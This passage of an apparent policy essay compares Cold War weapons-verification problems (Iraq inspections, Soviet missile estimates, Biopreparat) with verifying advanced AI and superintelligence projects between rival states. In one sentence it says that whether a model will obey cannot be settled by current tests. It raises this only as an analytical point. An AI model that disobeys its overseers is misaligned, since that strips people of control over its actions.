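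After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its stockpiles in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to suspect that he was still armed. Full openness might have reassured Washington, but it would have revealed his weakness to Iran. Coe and Vaynman give a second reason why he obstructed inspectors, which is that he feared they would help his enemies overthrow him.

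Historians dispute whether fear of weapons caused the Iraq war. Melvyn Leffler argued in a 2023 book that President George W. Bush genuinely feared another attack after September 2001. The political scientist Ahsan Butt argued in 2019 that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to demonstrate its power, in which case better verification might have changed the public justification but not the decision. The timing somewhat supports Butt's view, because inspectors were asking for only months to finish their work. But officials who distrusted the inspectors would have seen little point in waiting, so Leffler's view remains possible.

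### Programmes that nobody attacked

These four cases are famous because they led to conflict or nearly did, so they make unverified programmes look more dangerous than they usually are. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before revealing this in 1993, and no foreign government had bombed its nuclear sites.

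The United States attacked Iraq but not the Soviet Union, probably more because of the losses it expected than because of how uncertain it was about each country's weapons. US leaders thought they could defeat Iraq quickly and with few losses, but they could not expect that in a war with the Soviet Union.

Uncertainty can lead governments to underestimate a threat as well as exaggerate it. Garthoff describes some American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles that were too high and others that were too low.

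| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| **December 1957** | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| **October 1964** | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

The agencies had little information when they made the first forecast, and they tended to assume the worst. Satellites then gave them a good count of existing missiles, but they still had to guess what the Soviet Union would build next. They guessed too low for several years, partly because they assumed the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. When the real number turned out to be much larger, many officials became more alarmed about Soviet aims than they might otherwise have been.

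Garthoff criticises analysts for assuming, in many of these estimates, that underestimating a threat could be disastrous, while overestimating it would only lead the United States to buy more weapons than it needed. They almost never considered that the Soviet Union would respond to those purchases.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Visible from outside | What rivals feared | How fast the balance could shift |
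|---|---|---|---|
| **Tallinn missiles** | Sites and launchers, but not their purpose | A physical ability to stop warheads | Years |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | Some buildings, but little of the work inside | Physical stocks and the will to use them | Months after an order |
| **Able Archer** | Troops, aircraft and radio traffic | An intention to strike first | Minutes |
| **Iraq** | Much of it, once inspectors were inside | Hidden stocks and a nuclear programme | Months or years |
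| **Advanced AI** | Large data centres and chip sales, but not models | What a system can do, what it will do and what its owner will order | Unknown, possibly weeks |

AI falls between the Tallinn missiles and the biological programme in how much outsiders can count. Satellites can find large training sites, as they found the Tallinn launchers, but a finished model is easier to hide than a batch of anthrax.

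Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on this, since Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of it. Commercial laboratories train the strongest American and Chinese models, using the same kind of equipment that serves their customers. A company that reached superintelligence with its ordinary products would therefore not stand out the way a separate government project might.

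More evidence can settle doubts about a state's weapons more easily than doubts about its intentions. Analysts eventually used the Tallinn missile's performance and the location of its sites to work out whether it could intercept a warhead. Whether Iraq had stockpiles was also a question of physical fact. In 1983 the doubt was about intentions, which counting Pershing missiles could not have resolved, and even with access to archives historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed.

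AI raises doubts about both the system itself and its owner's intentions. Inspectors with access to a model's weights could measure much of what it can do, as they might have tested a captured missile. Whether the model will obey is also a fact about the model, but today's tests cannot settle it. What its owner will order is a question about intentions, like the one in 1983.

A finding about a physical weapon also tends to stay true for longer than one about an AI model, which a laboratory can retrain indoors in days. Some American analysts who accepted that the Tallinn missiles were meant for use against aircraft worried that the Soviet Union would upgrade them, and the CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* notes that concerns about Soviet missile defence lasted well into the 1970s. Such an upgrade would have required new radars, tests and construction, much of it visible.

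Cold War weapons changed slowly enough for governments to wait for evidence. McNamara expected to see Soviet MIRVs about three years before they were deployed in large numbers. Partly for that reason, he could study extra submarines, new land-based missiles and other hedges without committing money to build them. A government that expected only a few weeks' warning would have to buy such hedges in advance, whether or not the threat was real, and its rival would see them being built.

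How much warning governments would get depends on how AI develops. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. If they are right, gradual progress would make AI more like the missile cases, in which mistakes were expensive but governments had time to correct them. After a sudden leap, governments would be closer to Petrov's position and would have to act on what they already believed about the other side. American agencies needed about three years to work out what the Tallinn missiles were for. In that time, a leading AI laboratory could replace its best model several times.
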